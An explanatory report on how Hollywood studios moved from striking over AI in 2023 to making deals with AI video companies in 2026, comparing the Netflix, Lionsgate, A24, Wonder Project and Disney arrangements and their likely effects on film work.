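# Hollywood studios and AI start-ups: the deals, the tools and the effects on work

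## How Hollywood went from resisting AI to making deals

In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from displacing them, and its studios worried that technology companies would misuse their films. By the summer of 2026, Netflix had bought an AI company, the studio Lionsgate owned part of another, and Google had invested in the independent studio A24 as part of a research partnership. Both the disputes and the deals involve generative AI, which is software trained on many examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. A video model is a generative AI system that makes or alters moving images from text, pictures or existing footage.

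### How a film gets made

Films and series go through five stages, beginning with development. A producer, the person who raises the money and oversees the project, buys the rights to a story or finds an original one. A screenwriter turns it into a script, and somebody agrees to pay for it. A script that reaches the screen can easily spend five years or more in development, and some scripts never leave it.

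Pre-production is the planning stage, which typically takes three to six months. The director, who is in charge of the storytelling and the acting, works out the film's look with a production designer and with storyboard artists, who draw the film shot by shot. A casting director finds the actors, a location manager finds the places to film, and a production manager draws up the budget. For difficult shots, the team may also make a previsualization, which uses rough images or animation to show how the shot should go before anyone spends money on filming it.

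The shoot comes next and lasts five to eight weeks for a mid-range film. A blockbuster can employ hundreds or even thousands of people, while a low-budget independent film may need a crew of only eight or nine. The people on set include actors, camera operators working under a director of photography, lighting and sound crews, set builders, and costume and make-up staff. Working days often last 12 hours or more. The director and heads of department watch each day's raw footage, called dailies, to check their work.

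In post-production, an editor assembles the film from the chosen takes, a composer writes the music, sound staff mix the audio, and colourists adjust the picture so that shots from different days match. Visual effects artists add things that weren't filmed and remove unwanted ones, such as the wire holding up a stunt performer. Post-production can take from days to years. The last stage is release, which involves marketing the film and getting it into cinemas and onto streaming services and television.

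The effect of an AI tool on film work depends a good deal on the stage of production where it is used. Software that cleans up footage in post-production may affect the work of effects artists, but it doesn't change the shoot. Generating the landscape behind an actor, however, can remove the need to build a set or fly a crew to a location.

### Who the companies are

The major studios are the traditional Hollywood groups Disney, Universal, Sony, Paramount and Warner Bros. Together they took about 82% of the North American box office in 2025. They mostly choose, finance, market and distribute films, while separate production companies do the day-to-day filming. The five studios now have four owners. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, reported that Paramount closed its $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on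 6 October 2026 and that the combined company is now called Skydance.

An independent studio also finances and releases films, but outside those groups and with less money. Not all independents are tiny. Lionsgate, which owns the *John Wick*, *Twilight* and *Hunger Games* films, had about 4% of the 2025 box office, and A24, known for giving directors creative freedom, had about 3%.

Netflix commissions or buys films and series and streams them to its paying subscribers, so it does not depend on ticket sales for each title. It needs a very large number of titles, which gives it an interest in anything that makes production quicker.

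An AI start-up is a young company whose product is software. Runway, the start-up that comes up most often in this history, makes video models and sells access to them. Google is a technology giant, not a start-up or a studio. It has its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and owns a stake in Runway.

### The strikes and the first deals

Studios and performers both objected to generative AI at first. According to *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI*, a 2026 report by the French news agency AFP, studios feared misuse of their intellectual property, while actors feared becoming "little more than raw material for AI systems". Training a video model takes an enormous number of examples, and a studio's library is a vast collection of professionally shot footage. An AI company that trains on that library without paying could end up selling imitations of the studio's films. It could also imitate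 an actor's face and voice, and so could a studio.

For screenwriters, the risk was that a studio might have a program draft a script and then pay a writer less to fix it. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, struck from May to September 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November, and AFP describes AI as a central issue in that strike. Both strikes were also about pay, and both ended in contracts that set some limits on the use of AI.

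The tools of the time were also not very good. AFP mentions six-fingered hands and mouths that moved wrongly, which any viewer could spot. The actor and director Ben Affleck, who began looking closely at AI in production in 2022, had more technical complaints. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, he writes that the models "came up short" for filmmakers, and that a useful tool would have to represent details such as the distortion of a lens and the way light shifts across a scene. Getting these wrong is arguably a bigger problem for a professional than an extra finger, because a shot has to match the shots on either side of it. Affleck had started a company to fix such problems by then, so he was not a neutral critic.

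The first studio deal came less than a year after the actors' strike ended. On 18 September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a model on its catalogue for Lionsgate's own filmmakers to use. Meyer (2024), in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*, reported that the studio meant to begin with storyboards and move on later to things like explosions. Runway was an awkward partner for a company worried about its copyrights, because artists were suing Runway for infringement and a judge had refused the month before to dismiss the case. The news site 404 Media had also accused Runway of training on YouTube videos without permission. The deal was presumably tolerable because Lionsgate supplied the material knowingly and was, for the time being, the only user of the resulting model.

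By 2025, Lionsgate's partnership with Runway had run into limitations in generating AI films, according to TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*. Disney agreed that year to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but FutureParty's *Lionsgate Takes Stake In Runway AI*, a newsletter item from June 2026, describes that investment as "since rescinded".

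Attitudes were also softening outside the deals. Jon Peddie Research's *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep's clothing* notes that Netflix had already attracted attention for an AI effects scene in its series *El Eternauta*. Late in 2025, a group of people in film formed the Creators Coalition on AI, and hundreds in the industry signed on, including Affleck. Their statement, quoted in NPR's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026), was "not a full rejection of AI" but a call for "responsible, human-centered innovation". This position was less confrontational than a strike, and a studio could accept it without giving up much.

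### The deals of 2026

On 5 March 2026 Netflix announced that it was buying Affleck's little-known company, InterPositive. Affleck had incorporated it as Fin Bone LLC and never publicly acknowledged it, according to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026). Netflix did not give a price that day, and Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) reported that the company had about a dozen employees. AFP later put the price at $587 million for a staff of fewer than 20, or more than $29 million per employee.

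Bloomberg describes what Netflix bought as a post-production tool for jobs such as adjusting colours, applying effects and reframing shots. It does not make films from nothing. This made it easier to announce than a program that writes scripts or invents actors, though the timing was still delicate because Hollywood's unions were just starting a new round of contract talks. IATSE, the main union for camera operators, lighting technicians and other crew, told NPR that it does not comment on mergers and acquisitions. A little over a week before the announcement, Netflix had dropped its plan for a much bigger purchase, that of Warner Bros. Discovery, after Warner's board judged Paramount's offer superior.

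In April Wonder Project, a production company led by the director and producer Jon Erwin, started a joint venture called Innovative Dreams with Luma, a competitor of Runway. The venture films real actors without a green screen and then surrounds them with an AI-generated world, a method Erwin calls "hybrid" filmmaking.

Two more deals followed in June. On 11 June, Runway and Lionsgate announced that the studio had become a part-owner of the AI company and that the two would develop new projects together (Runway, 2026). On 22 June, Google and A24 announced a research partnership. Knapp (2026) reported in *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* that the deal came with an investment of about $75 million, Google's first in a film studio. The partnership's plans are still rather vague. In the announcement, Google promises tools shaped by the artists who use them and says that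 the specific goals and technical outputs "will evolve over time".

A24's audience reacted badly, and by the next day Howard (2026) was covering the backlash in *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well*. A24 answered that its work with Google would look nothing like "the prompted generation type of AI that people feel uncomfortable with", meaning AI that turns a typed description into finished pictures. A24 evidently accepted that its audience disliked that kind of AI, and asked people to believe that this project was different.

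| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May to November 2023 | Writers, then actors, strike, with AI among the issues |
| 18 September 2024 | Lionsgate and Runway announce the first deal between a studio and an AI video company |
| 2025 | Disney agrees to invest $1 billion in OpenAI; the deal later falls through |
| 5 March 2026 | Netflix announces its purchase of InterPositive |
| April 2026 | Wonder Project and Luma launch Innovative Dreams |
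| 11 June 2026 | Lionsgate takes a stake in Runway |
| 22 June 2026 | Google invests in A24 |
| 22 July 2026 | AFP reports that a "once wary" Hollywood is warming to AI |
| 6 October 2026 | Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery |

### "The creative process itself will remain untouched"

The AFP report of 22 July 2026 is broadly right that a wary industry waited while the technology improved and then began making deals, but it slightly overstates the role of Netflix's purchase in March, which it describes as opening a "floodgate". Lionsgate and Runway had been working together for a year and a half by then, so their June deal extended an existing relationship and may have had nothing to do with Netflix. A joint venture launched in April was probably under discussion before March.

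AFP also wrote that the five major studios had "officially stayed on the sidelines". That is hard to reconcile with Disney's billion-dollar agreement the year before, unless AFP left it out because it collapsed. The description does fit the three deals from March and June, in which the film-side partners were a streaming company and two independents.

AFP attributes the change of heart mainly to better tools. It says that AI video has "crossed a real threshold", even when it includes human characters, and quotes Runway, which sells the technology, as claiming in May that it can now be good enough "to become invisible". Runway's chief creative officer, Jamie Umpherson, also says people have had time to learn how to use the tools. A more telling figure comes from Ted Sarandos, co-chief executive of Netflix, who said in mid-July that about 300 Netflix titles had used generative AI, mostly in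 post-production. Sarandos has reasons to sound enthusiastic in front of investors, but a count of titles is more specific than a claim that the technology has crossed a threshold.

Throughout, the companies have insisted that "the creative process itself will remain untouched", in AFP's paraphrase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said that people and "their ideas, craft and judgment" would stay at the core of storytelling. Bela Bajaria, who runs Netflix's programming, went further and said new tools should not "replace the work of writers, directors, actors, and crews". Erwin's promise is narrower. He wants to preserve the relationship between the actor, the director and the camera, and says openly that the tools are there to enlarge the sets.

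When Runway and Lionsgate announced their June deal, Runway's co-chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, said that serious studios see AI as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". Yet Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had told the press in 2024 that the first Runway deal would save the studio money on production. Both can be true, since a studio may spend what it saves on more ambitious films, though it may also keep the money.

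A director could keep every creative decision while the number of people carrying those decisions out fell by half, so evidence that directors will stay in control does not show that crews will keep their jobs. AFP calls it an open question how many technicians, actors and camera operators the new methods will need. The only person in its report who sounds plainly worried is the actor Matt Damon, whose production company, run with Affleck, had signed a multi-year partnership with Netflix in the same week as the InterPositive sale. Damon was talking about *The Odyssey*, which Christopher Nolan shot across three continents, when he said he did not expect people to get "the resources to shoot movies that way for much longer".

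## What the studios and the AI companies give each other

A studio that wants to use generative AI can pay a subscription or licence fee and cancel if the software isn't good enough. Netflix, Lionsgate, A24 and Wonder Project all went further in 2026, but they made quite different deals.

### Netflix buys InterPositive

Netflix got InterPositive's software and all 16 members of its team. Affleck, who had been chief executive, became a senior adviser. According to The Next Web (2026), the sale grew out of a conversation that Affleck started with Netflix executives in the autumn of 2025. In the same week as the sale, Netflix signed a first-look deal with Artists Equity, Affleck and Damon's production company. The deal gives Netflix the first chance to take on the company's projects. Some of the price of InterPositive may therefore reflect a wish to keep a close relationship with Affleck, though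 it's hard to say how much.

On 11 March, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited people familiar with the terms, who said that the cash price for InterPositive was below $600 million and that its owners would earn more if the company met certain performance targets. Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its official financial report for January to March, lists one acquisition, completed in March for about $587 million in cash, but does not name the company. This is almost certainly the same deal, because Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) mentions buying InterPositive in that quarter. TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again* later treated it as such.

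The two accounts are consistent if $587 million is the lower cash price that Bloomberg's sources had in mind. Netflix's cash-flow statement supports this reading, because it shows $585.7 million spent on acquisitions by 31 March, when InterPositive could hardly have met many targets. If the $600 million ceiling is exact, only about $13 million is left for performance payments. That is surprisingly little for a deal of this size, and the ceiling may well be rounded. Either way, Netflix seems to have paid almost everything up front.

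The price looks smaller beside Netflix's other spending and income. Netflix spent $4.8 billion on films and series in the same three months, so InterPositive cost about as much as eleven days of that spending. Netflix also received a $2.8 billion termination fee that quarter, nearly five times the price of InterPositive, when Warner Bros. Discovery ended their deal in favor of one with Paramount.

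Netflix now has full control of the technology. It will offer the tools to the filmmakers and production companies that make its titles, and The Next Web reports that it has no plans to sell them. A director making a film for Disney, for example, can't use them. At Netflix, the tools will work alongside software from outside suppliers and from Eyeline, its in-house effects unit, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*.

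If the tools disappoint, Netflix bears nearly all of the loss. The former owners have their cash, the staff are free to leave, and there are no outside customers whose fees could recover part of the cost. There is little evidence of success so far. Sarandos told investors in July that results from the purchase were still in their "early days" (Fortune, 2026). On 1 October, Jones (2026), in *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals*, quoted Affleck as saying he had used AI "for lots of things" on his latest Netflix film, though he didn't want to spoil the illusion by saying which. Jones assumes the tools were InterPositive's, which is likely, but Affleck does not name them in the quoted remarks.

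### Lionsgate takes a share of Runway

The trade publication IBC reports that Lionsgate has an undisclosed equity stake in Runway but mentions no payment, so it is unclear what the studio gave in exchange.

The other benefits to Runway are clearer. Lionsgate is already a customer and uses Runway's software for previsualization, storyboards and finished shots. It is bringing some of its existing franchises to a joint development programme. It also agreed to be the presenting partner of Runway's AI festival that month. Michael Burns, its vice chairman, spoke of introducing the tools to more of the studio's filmmakers.

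A start-up could reasonably accept the use of a well-known studio's name and characters in place of cash. The name helps win over other studios, and famous characters make a better demonstration than anything Runway is likely to invent on its own. But it is only a guess that Lionsgate received shares in exchange for services, and the studio may have paid money for some or all of its stake.

In return, Lionsgate gets a claim on Runway's future value and a partner for new projects. The companies plan to develop original stories together but will begin with a series of short AI-generated episodes based on Lionsgate's existing franchises. They did not reveal which ones, according to TheWrap.

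Runway keeps control of its models. A small part-owner may get a vote on some company matters but can't decide what Runway builds or whom it sells to, and Google is among the other owners. Lionsgate can control its own use of the tools. Kathleen Grace, its chief AI officer, and an AI Steering Committee oversee its AI strategy, including the partnership with Runway. According to IBC, Lionsgate was reportedly the first Hollywood studio to hire a chief AI officer. Having someone in charge seems sensible, since Lionsgate depends on software it doesn't direct and still has to decide where to use it and when to look elsewhere.

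The stake might also help protect Lionsgate's share price. *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August the investment firm Anson Funds complained that Lionsgate's shares drop every time a new AI video model comes out. Investors presumably reason that if good-looking films become easy to generate, a studio's library of 20,000 titles is worth less. Shares in a maker of video models ought to rise then, offsetting some of the fall.

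That works only if Runway's models are among the successful ones and the stake is large enough to matter. The Runway deal did not reassure Anson, which two months later was again pressing the studio to change course for the AI era or find a buyer, according to *Lionsgate Activist Investor Urges Studio to Embrace AI or Sell Itself* (Bryant, 2026). Anson is an activist investor, which means it holds shares in a company and campaigns for changes it expects to raise their price. Its explanation of why the shares fall is therefore part of its campaign.

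If Runway failed, Lionsgate's shares in it could become worthless, and Lionsgate would have to move its productions to other software. It would still own *John Wick* and the rest of its library, but the projects the two companies had developed together would be harder to sort out.

### Google invests in A24

In A24's case, the technology company, Google, paid the studio. The *Wall Street Journal* put the investment at roughly $75 million, according to The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24*. Google confirmed the investment but did not give the amount.

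A24 gets money from Google, and its engineers and filmmakers get direct access to DeepMind's research and computing systems, according to the entertainment site mxdwn. Google gets shares in A24 and working directors' opinions on tools that are still in development. The agreement gives Google no access to A24's library or data, so Google can't use the deal to train models on the studio's catalogue. Lionsgate, by contrast, agreed in 2024 to let Runway train a model on its catalogue.

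mxdwn also reports that the investment is in line with the valuation in A24's earlier funding rounds. This suggests that Google did not pay much extra to get in, although mxdwn gives neither the valuation nor the size of Google's stake.

The $75 million is a tiny sum for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, was then planning capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, or more than $75 million every four hours. A financial return on A24 can hardly be the main attraction. The Next Web argues that Google benefits by making DeepMind the AI partner that filmmakers choose instead of resisting, and this seems right. A24's unusually good reputation could help with that. In surveys, more than half of moviegoers call themselves fans of the studio itself and not just of particular films.

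The research agreement runs for several years and is nonexclusive, so A24 can also use other companies' tools. An early project at A24 Labs uses AI to draw storyboards. Scott Belsky, the A24 partner who leads the technology division, told the *Journal* that AI companies are usually wrong to sell their tools on speed and low cost, because the aim should be better films. DeepMind presumably keeps control of its own models. Google's announcement does not specify who will own tools the two companies build together, and ownership could matter more to A24 than the $75 million.

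Taking an investor's money can also affect which films a studio is willing to release. The Next Web gives the example of Amazon, which dropped a nearly finished film about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a few days before the A24 announcement, reportedly because it made OpenAI look bad. Amazon has a $50 billion investment partnership with OpenAI. Google has far less at stake in A24, and there is no sign that it has interfered. But a director who wants to make an unflattering film about Google might now hesitate to take it to A24.

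If the research produces nothing useful, A24 still has the money, but it will have used its employees' time and perhaps lost some goodwill among the fans who disliked the announcement. The loss will be minor for Google, though a public falling-out with a studio that directors admire would be embarrassing.

### Wonder Project and Luma start a production company

Innovative Dreams, which Wonder Project and Luma launched on 16 April, is harder to classify. Two companies normally own a joint venture together, but in the launch announcement Luma (2026) does not claim to own any of this one. The announcement describes a standalone business inside Wonder Project's studio division, with Jon Erwin as founder and chief executive, and gives no price or division of ownership. Innovative Dreams may be closer to a film company with Luma as a favoured supplier.

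Wonder Project, an independent studio that makes programmes for what it calls the faith and values audience, contributes the director, the projects and a place to work. The new company has a research lab and a virtual production stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. On this kind of stage, actors can see and react to a digital setting while it is still taking shape. Luma contributes its generative AI tools, which it is adapting for film crews. They include Luma Agents, which can plan and carry out a creative job from start to finish.

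A third company, Amazon Web Services, provides the cloud computing. The announcement says it is also backing the business, but doesn't specify whether this means cash. Amazon Web Services is also an investor in Luma, Amazon MGM Studios is a partner on the first production, and Wonder Project reaches its subscribers through Amazon's Prime Video. This arrangement is convenient while the companies are on good terms, but it leaves a small studio dependent on one very large company for both its computing and its audience.

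Innovative Dreams wants outside customers, which Netflix does not want for InterPositive. It plans to offer its services to other studios at a range of budgets and to run training programmes for filmmakers. Wonder Project could earn back some of its costs this way, and Luma would get a showcase and regular feedback from real shoots. A studio may hesitate to hire a competitor's subsidiary, but Industrial Light & Magic, the effects company that Disney owns, has long worked on other studios' films.

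Luma controls the models, and Wonder Project controls Innovative Dreams, the company that works out how to film with them. If Luma closed, Innovative Dreams would still have its stage and crew, and it could presumably switch to another supplier's models after some rebuilding. If outside customers never came, Wonder Project would be left with an expensive facility mainly for its own use.

### The four deals compared

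| | Netflix and InterPositive | Lionsgate and Runway | Google and A24 | Wonder Project and Luma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Purchase | Equity stake | Investment by a technology company | New production company, described loosely as a joint venture |
| Price | About $587 million in cash | Undisclosed | About $75 million | Undisclosed |
| What the film company gives | Cash | Franchises, custom and publicity, possibly cash | Shares and filmmakers' feedback | Projects, a director and a stage |
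| What the film company gets | All the software and 16 staff | Shares in Runway and joint projects | Cash and access to DeepMind's research | Luma's tools, adapted for film crews |
| Who controls the technology | Netflix | Runway | DeepMind for its own models, unclear for joint tools | Luma for the models, Wonder Project for the filming method |
| Can other studios use it? | No | Yes | Probably | Yes, as paying clients |
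| If it fails | Netflix loses most or all of the price | Lionsgate's shares lose value and it needs new software | A24 keeps the money but may lose some goodwill | Wonder Project has a costly stage to fill |

### Why own the tools

A commentary in Fortune (2026) took the InterPositive purchase as an early sign that film and series makers will invest in tools as well as stories. Studios have decent reasons to do this, and secrecy is probably the easiest to understand. Some AI tools need footage long before a film is released. InterPositive's, for example, let a production build its own model from its dailies, according to TechRadar. A studio that rents such a tool must trust the outside company not to leak the footage or secretly train on it.

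A studio that owns an AI company can keep its footage in-house. A good contract can give some of the same protection, and A24 kept its library away from Google without buying an AI company. But a studio can't easily check what happens on another company's computers, and it may discover a breach only after the damage is done.

A studio that owns a tool can also keep it from competitors. Netflix refuses to sell InterPositive's software, which means giving up whatever other studios would have paid for it. That makes sense if Netflix expects the tools to give its own productions an advantage. But the advantage will last only until a rival can rent something equally good. InterPositive works on common problems, such as wrong lighting and missing shots, and many other developers have an incentive to solve them.

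Owning its own tools also gives a studio bargaining power. A studio that has planned its productions around one supplier's software is in a weak position when that supplier raises its prices. Netflix can compare any outside offer with what InterPositive and Eyeline can do, and even a slightly inferior tool of its own helps it negotiate. Variety India's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Filmmaking Startup InterPositive* reports that Netflix has usually preferred building to buying, and bargaining power helps to explain why it made an exception. Buying InterPositive also gave it a working team straight away and prevented competitors from buying the same team.

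These arguments are much stronger for Netflix than for most studios because Netflix makes so many productions. If Netflix eventually used InterPositive's tools on as many productions as Sarandos counted, about 300, the purchase price would come to about $2 million per production, before running costs. That is a lot for a documentary but not much for an expensive series. A24 releases far fewer titles, so the same purchase would be absurd for it.

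### Why rent them

The main argument against a studio owning its AI model is that models go out of date quickly. Luma released a video model called Ray3 in 2025, followed it with an improved version, Ray3.14, and by April 2026 had also released Uni-1, the first of a new family of models. A studio that rents from Luma can switch to the new model when it arrives, while one that owns its model has to build the replacement itself or watch competitors get better results from software anyone can rent.

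Netflix has partly protected itself by hiring the whole team and keeping InterPositive's tools compatible with those of outside suppliers. It could also run the controls InterPositive designed for filmmakers on a newer model from elsewhere. But 16 people would struggle to keep up with laboratories like DeepMind if the competition depended on the quality of the underlying model. The purchase looks better if filmmakers most need precise control over a few specific jobs, because a small team that understands film sets could stay ahead there for longer.

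A supplier can also withdraw a product. IBC reports that Disney's arrangement with OpenAI collapsed when OpenAI abruptly closed Sora, its video model. That is a fair reason to avoid long commitments to AI companies, or to own the technology outright, but it counts against taking a minority stake. OpenAI was still in business, and Disney's agreement to invest a billion dollars in it did not keep Sora open. A minority stake in Runway would give Lionsgate little more protection if Runway dropped a product that the studio relied on.

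Netflix avoids this problem because it owns InterPositive outright and alone decides whether its tools survive, but the people who understand the tools can still resign. Buyers often use performance payments to give sellers a reason to stay and make the product work. If those payments total only about $13 million, though, they are a weak incentive for people who have just shared in a $587 million sale.

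Many uses of AI don't need any of these arrangements. Martin Scorsese became an adviser to the image-generation start-up Black Forest Labs in June and used its model to storyboard his next film, The Next Web reports. The task was much like the early project at A24 Labs, and Scorsese could do it without a studio buying a stake in a company. Renting seems clearly better for storyboards, because the pictures never reach the screen and a replacement tool is easy to find.

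For a studio the size of Lionsgate or A24, renting AI tools with strict limits on what the supplier may do with the footage is probably the better choice for most other work too. A24's agreement is close to this, except that the supplier, DeepMind, is paying A24. If DeepMind's tools disappoint, A24 can try a competitor's model next year. Netflix can also switch, but it will already have spent $587 million.

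## What the major studios have done

None of the film companies in these four deals is a major studio. AFP wrote in July that the five majors had "officially stayed on the sidelines" of AI, but this was already wrong about Disney, unless AFP meant only the making of films and series. It was more accurate for the other four, although all of them were advertising for AI staff by then.

### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

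In December 2025 Disney agreed to let the public make videos of its characters with Sora, OpenAI's video model. OpenAI had introduced the model in early 2024 and in September 2025 released an app that made short, shareable videos from typed descriptions and let people insert themselves. The app had a million downloads in less than five days, TheWrap reported. The studios' trade association and SAG-AFTRA made copyright complaints about it.

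The licence was to run for three years and cover more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. In its announcement, Disney limited the list to "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded performers' likenesses and voices. A fan could have asked for Darth Vader, who wears a mask, or a drawn version of Iron Man, but not the actor who played Iron Man. These limits would have kept Disney out of most arguments about copying actors, which was probably the intention.

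Disney also meant to put a selection of the fans' videos on its streaming service, Disney+. In February 2026 it told investors about a "curated slate of Sora-generated content", which was part of a larger plan for short and vertical videos. Disney would also become a major customer of OpenAI, giving its employees ChatGPT and using OpenAI's models to build new features for Disney+.

The deal was financially unusual for a licensing agreement because Disney was going to pay the company that wanted its characters. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI for shares and also receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes these warrants as taking the place of a cash licence fee. Disney's return for licensing characters such as Mickey Mouse would therefore have depended on OpenAI's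 share price. Its stake would also have been too small to give it much influence over OpenAI. According to TheWrap, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February, before adding $110 billion of new money. At that price, $1 billion buys a little over 0.1% of the company.

Very little of Disney's agreement with OpenAI concerned how Disney makes films. The most relevant part was a plan to build unspecified "tools" with OpenAI's software, so AFP could reasonably leave the agreement out of an account of film production.

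### The closure of Sora

On the evening of Monday 23 March 2026, teams from Disney and OpenAI met to work on a Sora project. Thirty minutes after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora altogether. "It was a big rug-pull," a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report BusinessWorld published as *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*. OpenAI announced the decision publicly on Tuesday, a day after publishing a blog post about Sora's safety standards. The news that morning also surprised some of the people who worked on Sora.

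OpenAI's reasons for closing Sora had little to do with Disney. Sora needed a lot of computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Reuters reported that running the app left less for other OpenAI teams. The company wanted to concentrate on coding tools and corporate customers, and it kept the Sora researchers working on simulations of the physical world that could help robots. The app closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Other companies' software could keep using the model until 24 September.

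Disney lost no cash because the deal hadn't closed more than three months after it was announced. When Disney announced the investment in December, it was still subject to final contracts and board approval. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, Traube, a lawyer who wasn't involved in the deal, suggests the companies probably never reached final terms. If he is right, the investment might have fallen through even if OpenAI had kept Sora.

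Disney lost a planned product for Disney+, which it had described to investors only the month before. It also lost a legal outlet for fan-made videos of its characters and the chance to share in OpenAI's future value. Reuters reported, however, that the two companies were discussing other ways to work together or invest. OpenAI gave up its deal with the first major company to license content to Sora. A Disney spokesperson told TheWrap that the company respected OpenAI's decision and would "continue to engage with AI platforms".

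### The alliance with Adobe

On 9 November 2026 Disney announced a multi-year alliance with Adobe, which makes the image editor Photoshop and the video editor Premiere. Neither company gave a price. Adobe looks like a safer partner than OpenAI in at least one respect, because Adobe's main business is creative software, while OpenAI could close its video app and carry on with ChatGPT.

Adobe makes a general-purpose generative AI called Firefly and, through a related service called Firefly Foundry, builds private models for individual clients. Adobe (2026) says that Disney's models will learn the attributes of its characters, settings and visual styles. This presumably involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of material. An ordinary image model asked for a castle may produce any sort, whereas a model trained on *Frozen* should produce one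 that could plausibly stand in that film.

Adobe promises that the results will be "commercially safe" (roughly, that Disney can use them without infringing someone else's copyright) and "production-ready". Adobe is the seller, and it offers no test results for either claim.

The most specific uses are in theme parks. Researchers at Walt Disney Imagineering, the division that designs the parks, already have one custom Foundry model that turns hand-drawn sketches into fully rendered concept art and another that generates images true to a particular franchise. Adobe publicized this work in June, a month before AFP's report. The alliance also covers the development of Disney's cruise business.

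Adobe will also work with two of Disney's innovation centres. At StudioLAB, which tests new technology for the film studios, staff from both companies will "explore and expand internal creative workflows". At ESPN Edge, which does similar work for Disney's sports network, they will look for ways to engage fans and make better use of the network's archive. Joint projects have begun at both centres, but Adobe doesn't describe any of them.

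Much of Disney's alliance with Adobe is marketing. Adobe can promote its work with the parks and the cruise line, and it will be more visible on Disney's media platforms. The only Disney executive quoted in the announcement, Becca Vodnoy, works in corporate alliances, not in a film studio.

The announcement contains almost nothing about finished films. Adobe promises early access to its tools, along with engineers and researchers, "to support the Disney production pipeline", but it names no film or series and doesn't specify whether generated pictures may appear on screen. Some of that support could involve ordinary editing in Premiere, one of the listed tools. The opening summary is more modest and mentions "concept exploration" in the innovation labs. Concept art helps designers decide what to make, and audiences don't normally see it. The film side of the alliance therefore looks more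 like A24's early storyboard project than like Netflix's use of AI in post-production.

### Disney's own AI work

Disney's job adverts are more informative about its films. In late June the *Los Angeles Times* collected about 250 adverts from the five majors, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, and found that about 30 were related to AI. TechFeed gives several examples from Disney, which wanted researchers with PhD-level skills to work on computer graphics and AI for Pixar and other Disney productions. Its effects company, Industrial Light & Magic, was looking for a supervisor to develop new production methods that include AI. Skywalker Sound wanted someone to build models that generate soundtracks, separate voices and transfer the tone and pitch of one voice to other material.

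The jobs Disney advertised are specialized posts in the parts of the company that make pictures and sound, which suggests that the studio is not staying out of AI. The adverts don't show that Disney has working AI tools, and it may not have filled all of the jobs. Disney was also hiring three people for "content security", a job that includes assessing AI tools and protecting copyrights.

Disney's leaders have also become more open about this. Josh D'Amaro, the chief executive, said in August that AI was already helping to "enhance a creative process", according to *Disney And AI* (2026). Not all of his employees seem to share his enthusiasm. Cheng (2026), in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*, reported tensions as the new technology chief, Karandeep Anand, tried to get Disney's business units to adopt one approach to AI. Some resistance was likely anyway,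 since a sports network and an animation studio need quite different things from the technology.

### Universal, Sony, Paramount and Warner Bros.

The same adverts show that the other majors (Universal, Sony, Paramount and Warner Bros.) instead wanted AI staff mainly for marketing, distribution and audience analysis, according to *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza* (Bahamonde, 2026). A studio might use such staff to decide which trailer to show to whom, for example. This work doesn't directly affect how films are made, so AFP's description fits these four studios fairly well.

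The difference is weak evidence, though. Thirty jobs across seven companies is about four each, and one or two more adverts could have put Sony or Universal in the same group as Disney. Studios also hire outside companies for much of their effects work, and those companies can use AI without the studio adding staff. The Paramount and Warner Bros. adverts may already be out of date, because the two studios have had the same owner since October, and it may not want to keep two separate AI plans.

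The word "officially" also makes AFP's claim easier to defend, because a studio that uses AI quietly is still officially on the sidelines. One industry executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that studios "never talk about it in public", according to Semafor. Suing an AI company is not a reliable sign that a studio avoids AI either. Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image generator Midjourney, VideoWeek (2026) reports, but so is Disney, which is not on the sidelines.

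None of the seven companies advertised for people to build AI that writes scripts or creates actors, according to Slashdot.

### Amazon's studio

Amazon MGM Studios, which is not one of the traditional majors, has been much more open about AI than they have. Its adverts, like those of Disney and Netflix, were for creative uses of AI, including visual effects, animation, sound and dubbing. According to Slashdot, all three companies seem to be forming teams to develop their own generative models while continuing to use other companies' software. Amazon MGM has also launched a GenAI Creators' Fund, which The Peak cites as an example of a studio being more upfront about AI than its competitors.

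Albert Cheng, who leads the studio's AI unit, talks about costs in a way that Disney's executives avoid. "We can actually fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one," he says in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026). The ratio is striking, but it comes from the person whose job is to make the unit succeed. Cheng presents the savings as a way to make more films, not to employ fewer people.

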